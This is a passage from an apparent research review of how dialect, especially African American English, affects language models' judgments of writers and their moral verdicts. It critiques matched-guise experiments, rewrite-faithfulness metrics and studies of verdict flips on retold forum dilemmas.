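A significant net shift shows that the rewrites affected the verdicts, but the cause may not be style. Models can alter a text's meaning even when their instructions forbid it. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars. One student had concluded that the perks did not outweigh the cons, so perhaps America was not ready. Asked to correct only the grammar, Claude Haiku reversed the comparison, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and dropped the "perhaps". The models were given an expert's feedback on each draft, and some of the changes may have been attempts to act on it. An auditor would supply no such feedback, so the problem may be milder in an audit.

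Researchers often check rewrites with automatic scores for content preservation. BLEU, for example, counts the short word sequences that two texts share. Other scores compare embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent a text. None of these scores accounts for which changes the rewriter was supposed to make. If a rewrite of the car story gave the cousin a hair appointment instead of a job interview, nearly every word would still match the original, and BLEU would rate that rewrite above the faithful AAE one.

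Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, built a test set of 500 rewrites to expose this weakness. For each source sentence they made one rewrite that changed the style a lot and kept the content, and another that stayed closer to the original wording but contained a deliberate error. In one headline, the president of China has lunch with the Brazilian first lady instead of the Brazilian president. Three people rated how well each rewrite preserved the content, and Pauli and colleagues compared the automatic scores with their ratings:

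| Automatic check | Correlation with people, rewrites from earlier studies | Correlation with people, new test set |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| BERTScore (similarity word by word) | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3 70B, asked for a rating | 0.64 | 0.82 |

The figures in the last column are low partly because the researchers deliberately made the faithful rewrites look different from the originals and the faulty ones look similar. The scores did reasonably well in ordinary use. But a dialect audit resembles the new test set, since a good AAE version is worded very differently from the original and a serious error may involve a single word.

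Asking a model to compare the facts is clearly better. Llama's correlation with the human ratings was 0.88 on rewrites that turned slangy, ungrammatical sentences into formal ones. But Pauli and colleagues tested only single sentences, none of them in African American English. A model that misreads the habitual *she be bringing it back* as describing one occasion could approve a rewrite that makes the same mistake.

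People should therefore check at least some of the rewrites, though a small sample gives only limited assurance. Two reviewers read 100 of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's altered posts and judged that all of them kept the core conflict. Of these, 94 passed every check, and the rest had only minor faults. However, even with no failures in a sample of 100, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3%. In the invented audit that would be 30 accounts, as many as the entire net shift. Reviewers would use their time better by reading all 90 accounts whose verdicts flipped, without knowing which way each one went.

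### The rewriting model's own voice

A rewrite can keep every fact and still sound like the model that produced it. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) gave 300 personal narratives to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. He measured 13 features of the writing before and after, and all three models shifted each feature in the same direction. When he asked them to improve the stories, contractions fell by 31%, commas rose by 67%, and the share of texts with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. The results were similar when he asked only for a rewrite, and asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average change by just 32%.

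Some of these changes could affect a moral verdict. The rewrites contained more phrases such as "looking back", which can make a narrator seem thoughtful or sorry, and fewer words such as "because", which introduce a narrator's reasons. One narrator had only messaged a stranger who seemed upset, but Claude's rewrite gave this narrator a "deep, almost instinctive need" to see other people doing okay, even though Claude had been told to preserve the voice. The high embedding similarity between originals and rewrites, 0.84 to 0.90 on average, is weak evidence that the changes were mainly to form, given what Pauli and colleagues found, although van Nuenen takes it as confirmation.

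A person's original post and a model's AAE version differ in dialect and in whether a model wrote them. The second difference may affect the judge's verdict, because models can favor their own prose. For this reason, van Nuenen and Sachdeva did not use Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wrote the altered posts, as a judge. That precaution may not be enough. If models from three companies all drift towards the same polished style, a judge from one company may well favor prose written by another company's model.

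### Dialect that differs from what speakers write

Lin and colleagues hired 13 AAE speakers to rewrite 1,216 reasoning problems, rather than have a model write the dialect. The speakers checked one another's versions for naturalness, and people who did not speak AAE checked that the essential information was still there. The researchers then used GPT-4o to flag remaining errors. People reviewed everything it flagged and sent faulty versions back to the speakers. On average, the models answered 59.7% of the problems correctly in standard English and 52.9% in AAE.

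The researchers also inserted AAE grammar into the standard problems by rule. Accuracy fell less than it did with the speakers' versions, even when they inserted as many features as they could. An auditor who relies on such rules may therefore understate the effect of real AAE. Alternatively, the speakers may have changed more than dialect. For instance, an instruction to "encode" an answer became "wrap it up", which is less exact. The models date from 2024 and the problems had right answers, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to how much AAE affects moral verdicts today.

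When a model writes the AAE, the amount of dialect is hard to control. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) had models continue 100 excerpts from interviews with AAE speakers, with no instruction about dialect. A classifier found at least one of five AAE grammatical features in 5.0% to 7.5% of the models' turns, compared with 14% of the turns people actually spoke next. Telling a model to write as an African American instead risks an exaggerated, stereotyped portrayal, as in Dunlap and McCoy's interviews, where gangs and absent fathers appeared unprompted.

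People also often speak for several turns without using these features. De Timmerman and colleagues found none of the five in 37 of the 100 excerpts, although each excerpt had five turns and the interviewers were African Americans who knew the speakers well. An account full of AAE grammar gives the judge a strong signal but resembles few real accounts. A realistic account may contain so few features that the audit needs thousands of pairs to detect an effect. Testing both kinds of account would show whether the effect grows with the amount of dialect.

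Some researchers describe a person to the model instead of a style. Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, took 100 short character descriptions from the PersonaHub dataset and made 12 variants of each by adding an age, a level of education, a native language, or a gender or sexual identity. They had models rewrite test questions as each character would, without adding or losing information, but didn't list stylistic features to use. For fourteen characters, at least six of the ten models tested scored poorly on the rewritten questions in all three benchmarks. Nine of those characters had the label "less than high school-educated".

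This is an easy way to get a wide range of styles, but Truong and colleagues say that their characters do not show how any group actually writes. If a model's verdict shifts on the "teenager" version of the car story, it is responding to another model's imitation of a teenager. Their method of checking content would also be harder to use here. They asked a model whether the correct answer still followed from the rewritten text, but a moral dilemma has no single correct answer, and almost any detail might matter.

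### Separating style from the act of rewriting

The most useful thing to borrow from Truong and colleagues is their control. Besides the versions in character, they had the same model paraphrase every question in plain standard English. The paraphrase passes through the rewriting model too, so it picks up much of that model's voice without the style under test. Adding versions by AAE speakers would give an auditor of moral verdicts three informative comparisons:

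| Comparison | What a difference in verdicts would reflect |
|---|---|
| Original and the model's standard paraphrase | The rewriting model's voice and mistakes |
| The model's standard paraphrase and its AAE version | AAE as the model writes it, and mistakes peculiar to that version |
| Original and a version by AAE speakers | AAE as its speakers write it, and any liberties they took |

If the second and third comparisons agree, the rewriting model is unlikely to be the cause. If only the second shows a shift, the auditor should look for stereotypes in the rewriting model's AAE.

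Another control tests whether the judge is responding to unfamiliar text of any kind. Lin and colleagues added typos to the standard problems until the wording was as hard for the models to predict as the AAE wording. The two larger of the three models they tested this way still did worse on AAE. The same check would work for moral verdicts, though typos are not entirely neutral, because they can suggest a careless or poorly educated narrator.

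An auditor could get more lifelike AAE from the model by giving it a real text to imitate, an approach that Yang and Carpuat study. A stronger change of style generally loses some of the meaning. Yang and Carpuat reduced this loss by having the model analyze the sample's register before rewriting, but their measures of meaning include the kinds of similarity score that did so badly in Pauli and colleagues' test.

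### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues propose comparing a rewrite with a rewrite of the rewrite, instead of with the original. They tested the idea on film reviews, where they wanted to know whether a reward model cared if a review began with a vowel. It presumably did not. But the researchers had added typos only to the reviews that did begin with a vowel, and GPT-4o corrected typos whenever it rewrote anything. One misspelled review scored −7.6. GPT-4o's rewrite, which began with a consonant, scored −5.6, and when GPT-4o rewrote that version to begin with a vowel again, it also scored −5.6. The two methods give different estimates of the effect of the vowel:

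- comparing the original with the rewrite: −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0
- comparing the second rewrite with the first: −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0

The first method wrongly attributes the effect of the typos to the vowel. The second compares two texts that GPT-4o had already cleaned up. The extra step does not always matter as much. In another experiment, on the length of reviews, both methods gave estimates close to zero.

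To audit moral verdicts, the auditor would rewrite a standard English post in AAE, rewrite the result back into standard English, and compare the model's verdicts on the two rewrites. A fact lost in the first rewrite will normally be missing from both texts, so it can't make the verdicts differ.

Reber and colleagues prove that the unwanted changes cancel out on average under two assumptions, both doubtful here. One is that the rewriter's accidental changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. But a model may well misread AAE more often than standard English. If it turns *she be bringing it back with no gas* into "she is bringing it back with no gas", only the final standard version contains the mistake. AAE speakers could catch it by comparing the two texts.

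The other assumption is that accidental changes have the same effect in either style. This cannot always be true, because the probability of blame cannot exceed 100%. If a model already blames a narrator 98% of the time in AAE, making the narrator sound more self-satisfied can raise the figure by at most two percentage points, while the same change might raise it by ten in standard English. Choosing accounts on which the model is undecided reduces this problem, because the probability can then rise or fall by more.

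## Matched-guise tests: what models infer about a speaker from dialect

Researchers can test whether a model judges people less favorably for writing in a dialect by showing it a sentence and asking what sort of person would write it, with no moral dilemma involved. Several teams have done this with African American English (AAE), and their results are among the main reasons to suspect that dialect affects moral verdicts. But describing a narrator unfavorably is not the same as blaming them, so it matters exactly what these tests measure.

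### Adapting the test to language models

Lambert's listeners in Montreal rated French and English recordings without knowing that they were hearing the same people twice. Any difference in the ratings therefore had to come from the language, not the speaker's voice. Written text has no voice, so researchers who test language models keep the meaning the same rather than the speaker.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, put tweets into unfinished sentences such as *A person who says "…" tends to be*. They then measured how probable the model considered each of 37 adjectives, including "lazy" and "intelligent", as the next word. One tweet begins *I be so happy when I wake up*, and its Standard American English (SAE) counterpart begins *I am so happy when I wake up*. The prompt never mentions race. The score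 for an adjective is

q = average over pairs of log [P(adjective after the AAE tweet) / P(adjective after the SAE tweet)].

A positive score means the model associates the adjective more with AAE than with SAE. If "lazy" has a probability of 2% after the AAE tweet and 1% after the SAE tweet, the pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69. A pair with probabilities of 0.002% and 0.001% contributes just as much. The score therefore shows which dialect the model associates more with an adjective, but not whether the model is likely to use that adjective after either tweet.

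The researchers ran the test in two settings. In the meaning-matched setting, they used 2,019 AAE tweets and SAE translations of them. In the unmatched setting, they compared unrelated tweets from the two collections that Blodgett and colleagues assembled. The unmatched setting is more realistic, since people who speak different dialects also tend to write about different things, but it can't separate the effect of dialect from that of subject matter. The matched setting is the relevant one for moral verdicts on the same facts.

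Even there the match is imperfect. A longer version of the paper, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), prints some of the pairs. One translator turned *I'm finna go to sleep* into "I am finally going to sleep", although *finna* means "about to". Another replaced a racial slur, which the AAE writer had used casually, with "a guy". The translators also added commas and full stops. Some of the difference in how models judge the two versions may therefore come from the slur or the punctuation rather than from dialect.

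### What older models associated with AAE

Hofmann and colleagues tested twelve versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The newest was a 2023 version of GPT-4, so all of the models tested are now old.

The adjectives that GPT-2 and RoBERTa linked most strongly with African American English were "dirty", "stupid", "rude", "ignorant" and "lazy". GPT-4's were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". But when Hofmann and colleagues asked GPT-4 explicitly about Black people, the top adjectives were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". They call the response to unlabelled dialect covert bias and the response to a named group overt bias. GPT-3.5, whose training included human ratings of its answers, had much more favorable overt associations than GPT-3, but its covert associations were not significantly better. People who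 ask a chatbot about a quarrel seldom state their race, so covert bias is the greater concern for moral verdicts.

The researchers also concluded that the covert stereotypes were more negative than any that psychologists had ever recorded in people, including American students surveyed in 1933. This comparison is rather loose because the students picked adjectives for a group that the survey named, while the models reacted to tweets. A fairer comparison would use people's reactions to the same tweets.

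Some features of AAE had much more effect than others. Hofmann and colleagues measured how much more a feature raised the probability of adjectives from the 1933 stereotype than of other adjectives. Habitual *be* scored 0.111, but leaving the *-s* off a verb scored only 0.013. In the car story, *she be bringing it back* would probably damage the narrator's image more than *my cousin borrow my car*. Sentences with at least three AAE features scored higher than sentences with one (0.069 versus 0.029), so a narrator who uses the dialect lightly should be stereotyped less.

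To check whether the models were simply reacting to bad English, the researchers randomly altered letters and words in the SAE tweets. The damaged tweets scored 0.048 and the AAE tweets 0.097, even though the damaged text was much harder for the models to predict, so unfamiliarity alone does not explain the effect of AAE. Still, random errors produced about half that effect, which suggests that spelling mistakes may also count against a narrator. Part of the effect of random errors may arise because random deletions sometimes recreate AAE features such as a missing *is*. An error that does not exist in AAE, *he am going*, had no significant effect. The researchers ran the tests of damaged text on only the three oldest models.

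Hofmann and colleagues then replaced the adjectives with 84 occupations. The models linked "psychologist", "professor" and "economist" most strongly with SAE, and "cook", "soldier" and "guard" with AAE. Across the four models with usable figures, how strongly a job was linked with AAE explained about 19% of the variation in how prestigious people consider the jobs. For GPT-3.5 alone, it explained 2%, which could be due to chance.

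### Guilty on the strength of a tweet

In this work, the criminal trial experiments come closest to a moral verdict. In one, the researchers told the model that someone was accused of an unspecified crime, quoted a tweet as the defendant's words, and ended the prompt with *He should be*. They compared the probabilities of "convicted" and "acquitted", adjusted for the model's general preference for either word, and counted the word that scored higher. In the other, they told the model that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, and the choice was between life and death.

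| Model | Convicted, AAE | Convicted, SAE | Death sentence, AAE | Death sentence, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67.3% | 63.6% | 39.4% | 29.2% |
| RoBERTa | 72.7% | 60.9% | 33.4% | 30.0% |
| T5 | – | – | 13.1% | 13.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-4 | 49.8% | 35.3% | 10.5% | 6.2% |
| All | 68.7% | 62.1% | 27.7% | 22.8% |

T5 has no conviction figures because its vocabulary lacks the two words. The overall pattern is consistent, although two of the smaller versions, RoBERTa base and T5 base, chose death more often for SAE.

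The tweets were about things like bad dreams, midterms and being too tired to stay awake, so they gave no evidence about the crime. A sensible judge with no other evidence would acquit everyone. The models had to choose a verdict anyway, so even a faint association between dialect and criminality could decide the outcome. The difference of 14.5 percentage points for GPT-4 therefore shows how dialect shifted its verdicts when there was little else to go on, not how many real defendants, or narrators, it would have treated differently.

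A forum post contains much more evidence. The car story has six facts, and a model that uses them can rely less on what it infers about the writer. The effect could nearly disappear where the facts are clear but persist in close cases. Many forum posts are close cases, as the disagreement between models over the emergency contraception story suggests.

The two trials also require different judgments. Deciding whether to convict depends mostly on credibility. In the murder case, the prompt states what the defendant did, and the model decides only how harshly to punish it. This is closer to judging a narrator who admits refusing the car, except that the narrator gives reasons and the prompt gives none for the murder.

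The breakdown by setting raises another doubt. In the matched setting, the models convicted 67.6% of the time for AAE tweets and 59.1% for their SAE translations. In the unmatched setting, the rates were 70.9% for AAE and 68.2% for SAE, so real tweets from the white-aligned collection led to slightly more convictions than the matched AAE tweets. Those real tweets include swearing and complaints about traffic, and the models may have favored the translations partly because they were unusually neat and mild. If so, some of the 8.5-point gap in the matched setting is a preference for tidy prose over tweets. This explanation doesn't fit the death sentences, where the gap was larger in the unmatched setting (28.4% for AAE and 19.9% for SAE) than in the matched setting (27.3% and 24.3%).

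### Rating two writers side by side

In those experiments, the model read one text at a time. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate each tweet in the same 2,019 pairs from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model that the researchers call GPT-4.0-mini. Each model rated the tweets separately and in pairs, in both cases with and without a label naming the dialect.

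When the models rated unlabelled tweets separately, they scored the AAE tweets worse on nearly every trait. The differences were largest for articulation, incoherence and unsophistication, with a standardized difference (Cohen's *d*) above 0.5 for all three models. For articulation, *d* ranged from about 0.59 to 0.69. Scores for determination hardly differed, with *d* below 0.2.

Most of the gaps grew when the models rated both tweets side by side. DeepSeek's values of *d* rose by 52% on average. The table below gives the gap for each trait in the side-by-side ratings, divided by the typical spread of the ratings, using the means and standard deviations that Kondapally and colleagues report. Their *d* divides by the spread of the differences within pairs, so it is not directly comparable. Positive numbers mean that the AAE tweets were rated less favorably.

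| Trait | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4.0-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articulation | 1.9 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Incoherence | 1.8 | 0.9 | −1.0 |
| Unsophistication | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Sophistication | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Stupidity | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Intelligence | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Laziness | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Politeness | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Calmness | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Rudeness | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
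| Aggression | 0.4 | 0.2 | – |
| Determination | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The figures for GPT-4.0-mini need some caution because its incoherence ratings favor AAE, which contradicts the text of the paper. The table omits its aggression score because the published average of 1.20 and standard deviation of 1.08 are impossible together on a scale from 1 to 5. Llama refused to rate about 40% of the tweets on their own but only 11% of the pairs, so the two sets of ratings do not cover the same tweets. Two other versions of Llama did not consistently show more bias when rating tweets in pairs than when rating them on their own.

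The prompt also told the models to rate "the content" of each tweet, not its author. Two tweets with the same content should be equally lazy, so this instruction makes the laziness ratings harder to justify. It makes the articulation ratings easier to justify, because articulation could mean closeness to standard written English.

Side-by-side rating matters because people sometimes give a chatbot both sides of an argument. A couple might each type an account, or the narrator of the car story might paste in the cousin's messages. If the cousin says the tank was never empty, the model has to judge which account is more credible, and a small difference in how careful or honest the two seem could settle it. A bias against one party then helps the other. When only the narrator writes, the model sees none of the cousin's writing, so her style can't give her an advantage.

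The experiment probably overstates how much dialect would affect a model's verdict in a real dispute, though. The two tweets in each pair had the same meaning and differed in little except dialect and spelling. Two people in a real dispute give different facts and reasons, which would also influence the verdict. Kondapally and colleagues did not ask the models which of two people was at fault.

### Naming the dialect

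Labelling the tweets as AAE or SAE had mixed effects. When DeepSeek and Llama rated tweets separately, the labels somewhat reduced the gaps. In side-by-side ratings, the labels widened the gaps for DeepSeek and GPT-4.0-mini. This widening seems to conflict with the flattering adjectives that GPT-4 produced when Hofmann and colleagues explicitly mentioned Black people.

A study of German helps to explain the conflict. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) took 350 Wikipedia passages in seven dialects, including Bavarian and Alemannic, and paired each with a standard German translation. They attributed the two passages to Writer A and Writer B and asked ten models to assign adjectives to one or the other. In another task, the models made decisions about the writers, such as which should visit a job stall hiring psychiatrists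 and which a stall hiring farmworkers. The researchers repeated both tasks after replacing the passages with only a description, such as "Writes in Alemannic German dialect".

Bui and colleagues scored the results from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias and 1 means that every choice followed the stereotype. On education, GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 for adjectives and 0.91 for decisions when it read the passages, so about 19 in 20 decisions matched the stereotype. Because the models had to pick one writer each time, a slight but steady preference would score as high as a strong one. They also found that bias was stronger against dialect than against randomly damaged standard German on every trait except friendliness.

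In the decision task, naming the dialect and showing a passage written in it gave significantly different results in 52 of 60 comparisons, and naming it produced more bias in 88% of those. The most likely reason is that "Black" and "dialect speaker" are different kinds of label. Developers have worked hard to stop models from disparaging racial groups by name, but have paid much less attention to dialects. A narrator who told a chatbot "I'm Black" might get a different reaction from one who told it "I write in dialect", and neither reaction would predict how the model treats someone who writes in dialect without mentioning it.

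The German results also show that race is not necessary for this kind of bias, since the stereotypes about these dialects concern rural life and little schooling.

### Retests on newer models

Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models between January and March 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. More capable models have come out since. He wrote 35 short texts in Standard American English and African American English and asked the models yes-or-no questions about each text or its author.

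| Judgment | Change in "yes" answers for AAE, in percentage points | Models that moved in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −77.4 | 19 of 19 |
| Educated | −68.8 | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable | −30.5 | 19 of 19 |
| Intelligent | −17.9 | 16 of 19 |
| Self-disciplined | −14.8 | 16 of 19 |
| Angry | +15.3 | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic | +9.1 | 18 of 19 |

Törnberg sees no linguistic basis for the penalty on professional tone. That is debatable, because many AAE speakers switch to SAE at work, and a model's rating of an AAE message as unprofessional may accurately reflect this convention. The differences in judged anger and self-discipline are harder to defend. They are also smaller, and each was statistically significant in only 9 of the 19 models.

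He found the same split between covert and overt cues as Hofmann and colleagues. When he kept the text in standard English and changed only the name, all 19 models rated people with typically Black names as slightly more hireable than those with typically white names, by 3.1 points on average. An auditor who tested only names would conclude that the models favored Black applicants.

Another retest found much weaker effects. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, used 260 of the same tweet pairs and had ten open-weight models consider each writer as a tenant, neighbor or roommate. On average, AAE raised the score *q* for negative adjectives by 0.154, which means such an adjective was about 17% more likely after the AAE version of a tweet than after the SAE version. The standardized effect was 0.18.

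As a baseline, Abdullah and Orji compared people who like red with people who like blue. This meaningless difference moved the scores nearly as much as dialect did. African American English (AAE) also made opposite descriptions of a roommate, "dirty" and "clean", both more likely. The method therefore partly measures instability in the models' word choices. Abdullah and Orji argue that the pattern of the changes matters more than their size, since the strongest increases for AAE were on words such as "shady" and "unwelcome". That is reasonable, but picking out the highest-scoring words after seeing the results makes any pattern look stronger than it is.

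In another test, the models linked Nigerian Standard English, a formal variety, with fewer negative adjectives than the SAE tweets. This fits the suspicion that some of the favorable judgments researchers attribute to standard dialect are due to tidy prose.

The training data may explain why these associations have lasted. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), AAE makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets. Hofmann and colleagues point out that the web also contains parodies of AAE by people who don't speak it. With so little real AAE in the data, a good deal of what a model learns about the dialect may come from parodies that mock it.

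### From a worse impression to a harsher verdict

The argument for expecting biased moral verdicts is that dialect lowers a model's rating of the narrator, and that a lower rating leads the model to blame the narrator more for the same act. The experiments strongly support the first claim. Old and new models from many companies rate AAE writers worse, although the size of the gap depends on the method. The second claim is an assumption. Kondapally and colleagues say that their ratings "do not directly translate to downstream decision outcomes", and Abdullah and Orji say much the same about their probabilities.

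One reason for doubt is that the largest gaps are on traits with little bearing on blame, such as how articulate or educated the narrator seems. The gaps are smaller for rudeness, aggression and anger, which are more relevant because a model that interprets *I told her no* as aggressive may infer a crueler refusal. Suppose that dialect raises a model's rating of the narrator's rudeness by 0.4 standard deviations, as in the side-by-side ratings, and that each standard deviation of rudeness raises the chance of blame by 10 percentage points, a figure invented for illustration. Dialect would then raise the chance of blame by 4 points through rudeness. That effect would matter across millions of conversations, but detecting it would take an audit of roughly a thousand accounts.

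A low opinion of a speaker can also lead to leniency. People often expect less of someone who seems uneducated, just as the mock jurors seemed to expect less of a hesitant child. A model might excuse the AAE narrator for never bringing up the gas, while holding a more polished narrator to a higher standard. This leniency would be condescending, but it would push the verdict the other way, and the two effects could cancel out.

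The German experiments show that the adjectives a model assigns to a writer can be a poor guide to its decisions about that writer. Germans tend to regard some dialect speakers as friendly, but when Bui and colleagues asked models to assign adjectives, most of the significant results linked the dialect writer with unfriendliness. When the same models had to decide which writer should welcome a chatty new colleague and which a distant one, they tended to match the dialect writer with the chatty colleague, which implies that the dialect writer is the friendlier one.

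The criminal trials avoid this problem because they measure a judgment directly, rather than a trait that might influence one. AAE has also led human mock jurors to return more guilty verdicts. But the models in the criminal trials were told nothing about what the defendant had done, and they answered with a single word. A current chatbot judging the car story would be told what happened and would usually explain its answer. Giving reasons might tie the verdict more closely to the facts, or it might only supply a respectable justification for a verdict that the dialect had already influenced.

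A better test would collect trait ratings and verdicts on the same retold dispute. If a model rated the AAE narrator of the car story as ruder than the standard English narrator and also blamed the AAE narrator more often, the researcher could add a line to both versions that makes the refusal clearly polite. If the differences in rudeness and blame both disappeared, the impression of rudeness was probably causing the difference in blame. If only the difference in rudeness disappeared, the dialect would be affecting the verdict in some other way, such as through a misreading of *she be bringing it back*.

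## Moral dilemmas retold: what changes the verdict

Several teams have retold moral dilemmas and recorded how models' verdicts changed, but instead of style they varied who narrates, how the narrator feels, which pronouns appear, or what irrelevant details surround the story. Some of these changes give the model new moral information that might reasonably affect its verdict. Others change only the wording, so they come closer to testing style.

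### Eleven versions of each post

In the largest of these experiments, van Nuenen and Sachdeva had Gemini 2.5 Flash write eleven new versions of each of 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole. Four models then judged every version, for a total of 129,156 judgments. A judgment counted as a flip if the model's label for the new version differed from the one it gave most often in three readings of the original.

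| Family | Change | Example | New or lost moral information? | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Remove a sentence | The narrator's age, height and weight disappear from a post about body image | Sometimes | 7.9% |
| Surface | Change a trivial detail | A conversation now happens over breakfast | No | 6.9% |
| Surface | Add an irrelevant sentence | The weather was unusually warm | No | 8.1% |
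| Persuasion | Narrator admits doubt | "I feel like I messed up here" | Yes | 10.5% |
| Persuasion | Others criticize the narrator | "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | Yes | 11.6% |
| Persuasion | Narrator admits a habit | "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" | Yes | 12.1% |
| Persuasion | Narrator claims innocence | "I don't think I did anything wrong here" | Yes | 11.0% |
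| Persuasion | Others support the narrator | "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | Yes | 9.1% |
| Persuasion | The other party has a habit | "They've done this kind of thing before" | Yes | 10.6% |
| Point of view | First person, no forum language | "Am I at fault?" replaces "AITA" | Not intended | 21.3% |
| Point of view | Third person | The narrator becomes "the main person" | Not intended | 27.3% |

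Across all eleven versions, 12.4% of verdicts flipped. The averages for each family hide large differences between the models:

| Model | Surface | Persuasion | Point of view | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% | 9.8% |
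| All | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% | 8.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the surface edits changed verdicts little more often than a second reading of the same text would. But their noise floor is too high for this comparison, because it counts any disagreement among three readings. That is why DeepSeek's verdicts seem to change less often for edited posts (8.2%) than for identical ones (13.4%). Against a fairer floor of roughly 3% to 5.5%, the surface edits probably changed a few verdicts in every hundred. The flip rate for the point-of-view versions is far above either floor.

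### Close cases flip most

Flips were more common when the model was already undecided. To measure how undecided each model was, van Nuenen and Sachdeva had it judge 200 of the original posts 15 times each. If a model was nearly unanimous about a post, its predicted chance of flipping after a rewrite was 15% to 25%, depending on the model. If it was split about ten to five between two labels, the chance was 35% to 55%.

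Original verdicts of NAH (neither at fault) and ESH (both at fault), which treat both parties alike, flipped most often, and NTA (only the other party at fault) flipped least often. The paper's flip rates for individual labels are too high to fit the overall average of 12.4%, so the ranking of the labels is more trustworthy than the rates themselves.

Some versions flipped many verdicts but produced only a small net shift in one direction. The three rewrites intended to make the narrator look worse flipped only about 11% of verdicts, but 1,931 of those flips moved the narrator from cleared to blamed and 601 did the reverse. The net shift was about 3.8 percentage points towards blame. The point-of-view versions flipped more than twice as many verdicts, but their net shift towards blame was only about 2.5 points. If a dialect worked like the changes in point of view, it would make verdicts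 less predictable for its speakers without making them much harsher on average.

### Why insisting on innocence backfired

In one post, the narrator's girlfriend often becomes very anxious after drinking caffeine. She asked for a cup of Earl Grey, the narrator gently tried to talk her out of it, and she felt judged. Three of the four models blamed nobody, and the fourth blamed the girlfriend. The original post ended by asking whether the narrator was in the wrong. The rewrite replaced that question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here". Given the rewrite, three models blamed the narrator alone, and Claude called the narrator's behavior "paternalistic".

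Overall, the three rewrites intended to help the narrator moved more verdicts towards blame (1,404) than towards clearing the narrator (938). Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that models use a rule of thumb that self-criticism sounds honest and self-defense sounds suspicious. People use similar rules, and someone who is sure they did nothing wrong may well have missed how the other person felt.

Another possible cause is that the rewrite removed signs of remorse. Gemini had to add the claim of innocence and also remove or replace anything that contradicted it, such as "I probably overreacted". In one post, it deleted "I felt bad for blowing up". Losing a sentence like that could make a narrator look worse even if the model giving the verdict had no objection to self-defense.

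Adding self-doubt also moved verdicts towards blame, which counts against this explanation, because it shows that models don't simply judge narrators more leniently for questioning themselves. But "I feel like I messed up" is closer to a confession than "I felt bad", so the two may have different effects. A researcher could separate the explanations by only adding the claim of innocence to some posts and only deleting the remorse from others.

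A model may react to how sure a narrator sounds. The mock jurors at Duke found confident witnesses more believable, whereas these models were harder on narrators who were confident of their own innocence. The two results are compatible, because a witness who is certain about how long an ambulance took is reporting a fact, while a narrator who is certain of being in the right is judging their own conduct. Someone from a community where people speak bluntly could therefore be more readily believed about the facts but receive a less sympathetic verdict.

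### "Surface" edits did not change the style

Despite their name, the "surface edits" changed content and kept the narrator's way of writing. Gemini added, removed or altered a small piece of content in each post, but never changed spelling, grammar, punctuation or dialect, so the 7.5% does not show that models ignore superficial features of writing. Some of the content may also have been relevant. In a post about body image, a reader might reasonably want to know that the narrator is a 21-year-old woman who weighs 200 pounds, and one edit removed a sentence of that kind.

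The result therefore provides almost no evidence about how a model would judge the misspelled or AAE versions of the car story. Those versions keep every fact but reword nearly every sentence, which is the opposite of what the surface edits did.

### What else changed with the point of view

The point-of-view versions look more relevant, since Gemini reworded the posts and kept the quarrels. Most of the instability in their verdicts probably had little to do with point of view. The original posts were already in the first person, so the first-person version kept that point of view, but it removed the forum's slang and ended with a general question such as "Am I at fault?". These changes flipped 21.3% of verdicts. Switching to the third person as well raised the figure by only six percentage points.

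A more likely cause is that the models had to answer differently worded questions. According to the paper's appendix, the prompt for the original posts named the forum and asked whether the poster was "the asshole", with the forum's five labels as the options. The prompt for the first-person versions called the story an "ethical dilemma" and offered labels such as "At_Fault" and "Everyone_At_Fault". The third-person versions had a third prompt, with labels such as "Main_At_Fault".

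These labels differ slightly in meaning. A person who forgets to return a call may be at fault without being an asshole, so a model could give different labels to the same story and still be consistent. Mentioning the forum in the prompt could also make a model more lenient, because the forum's users clear most narrators and the model may have learned this from its training data.

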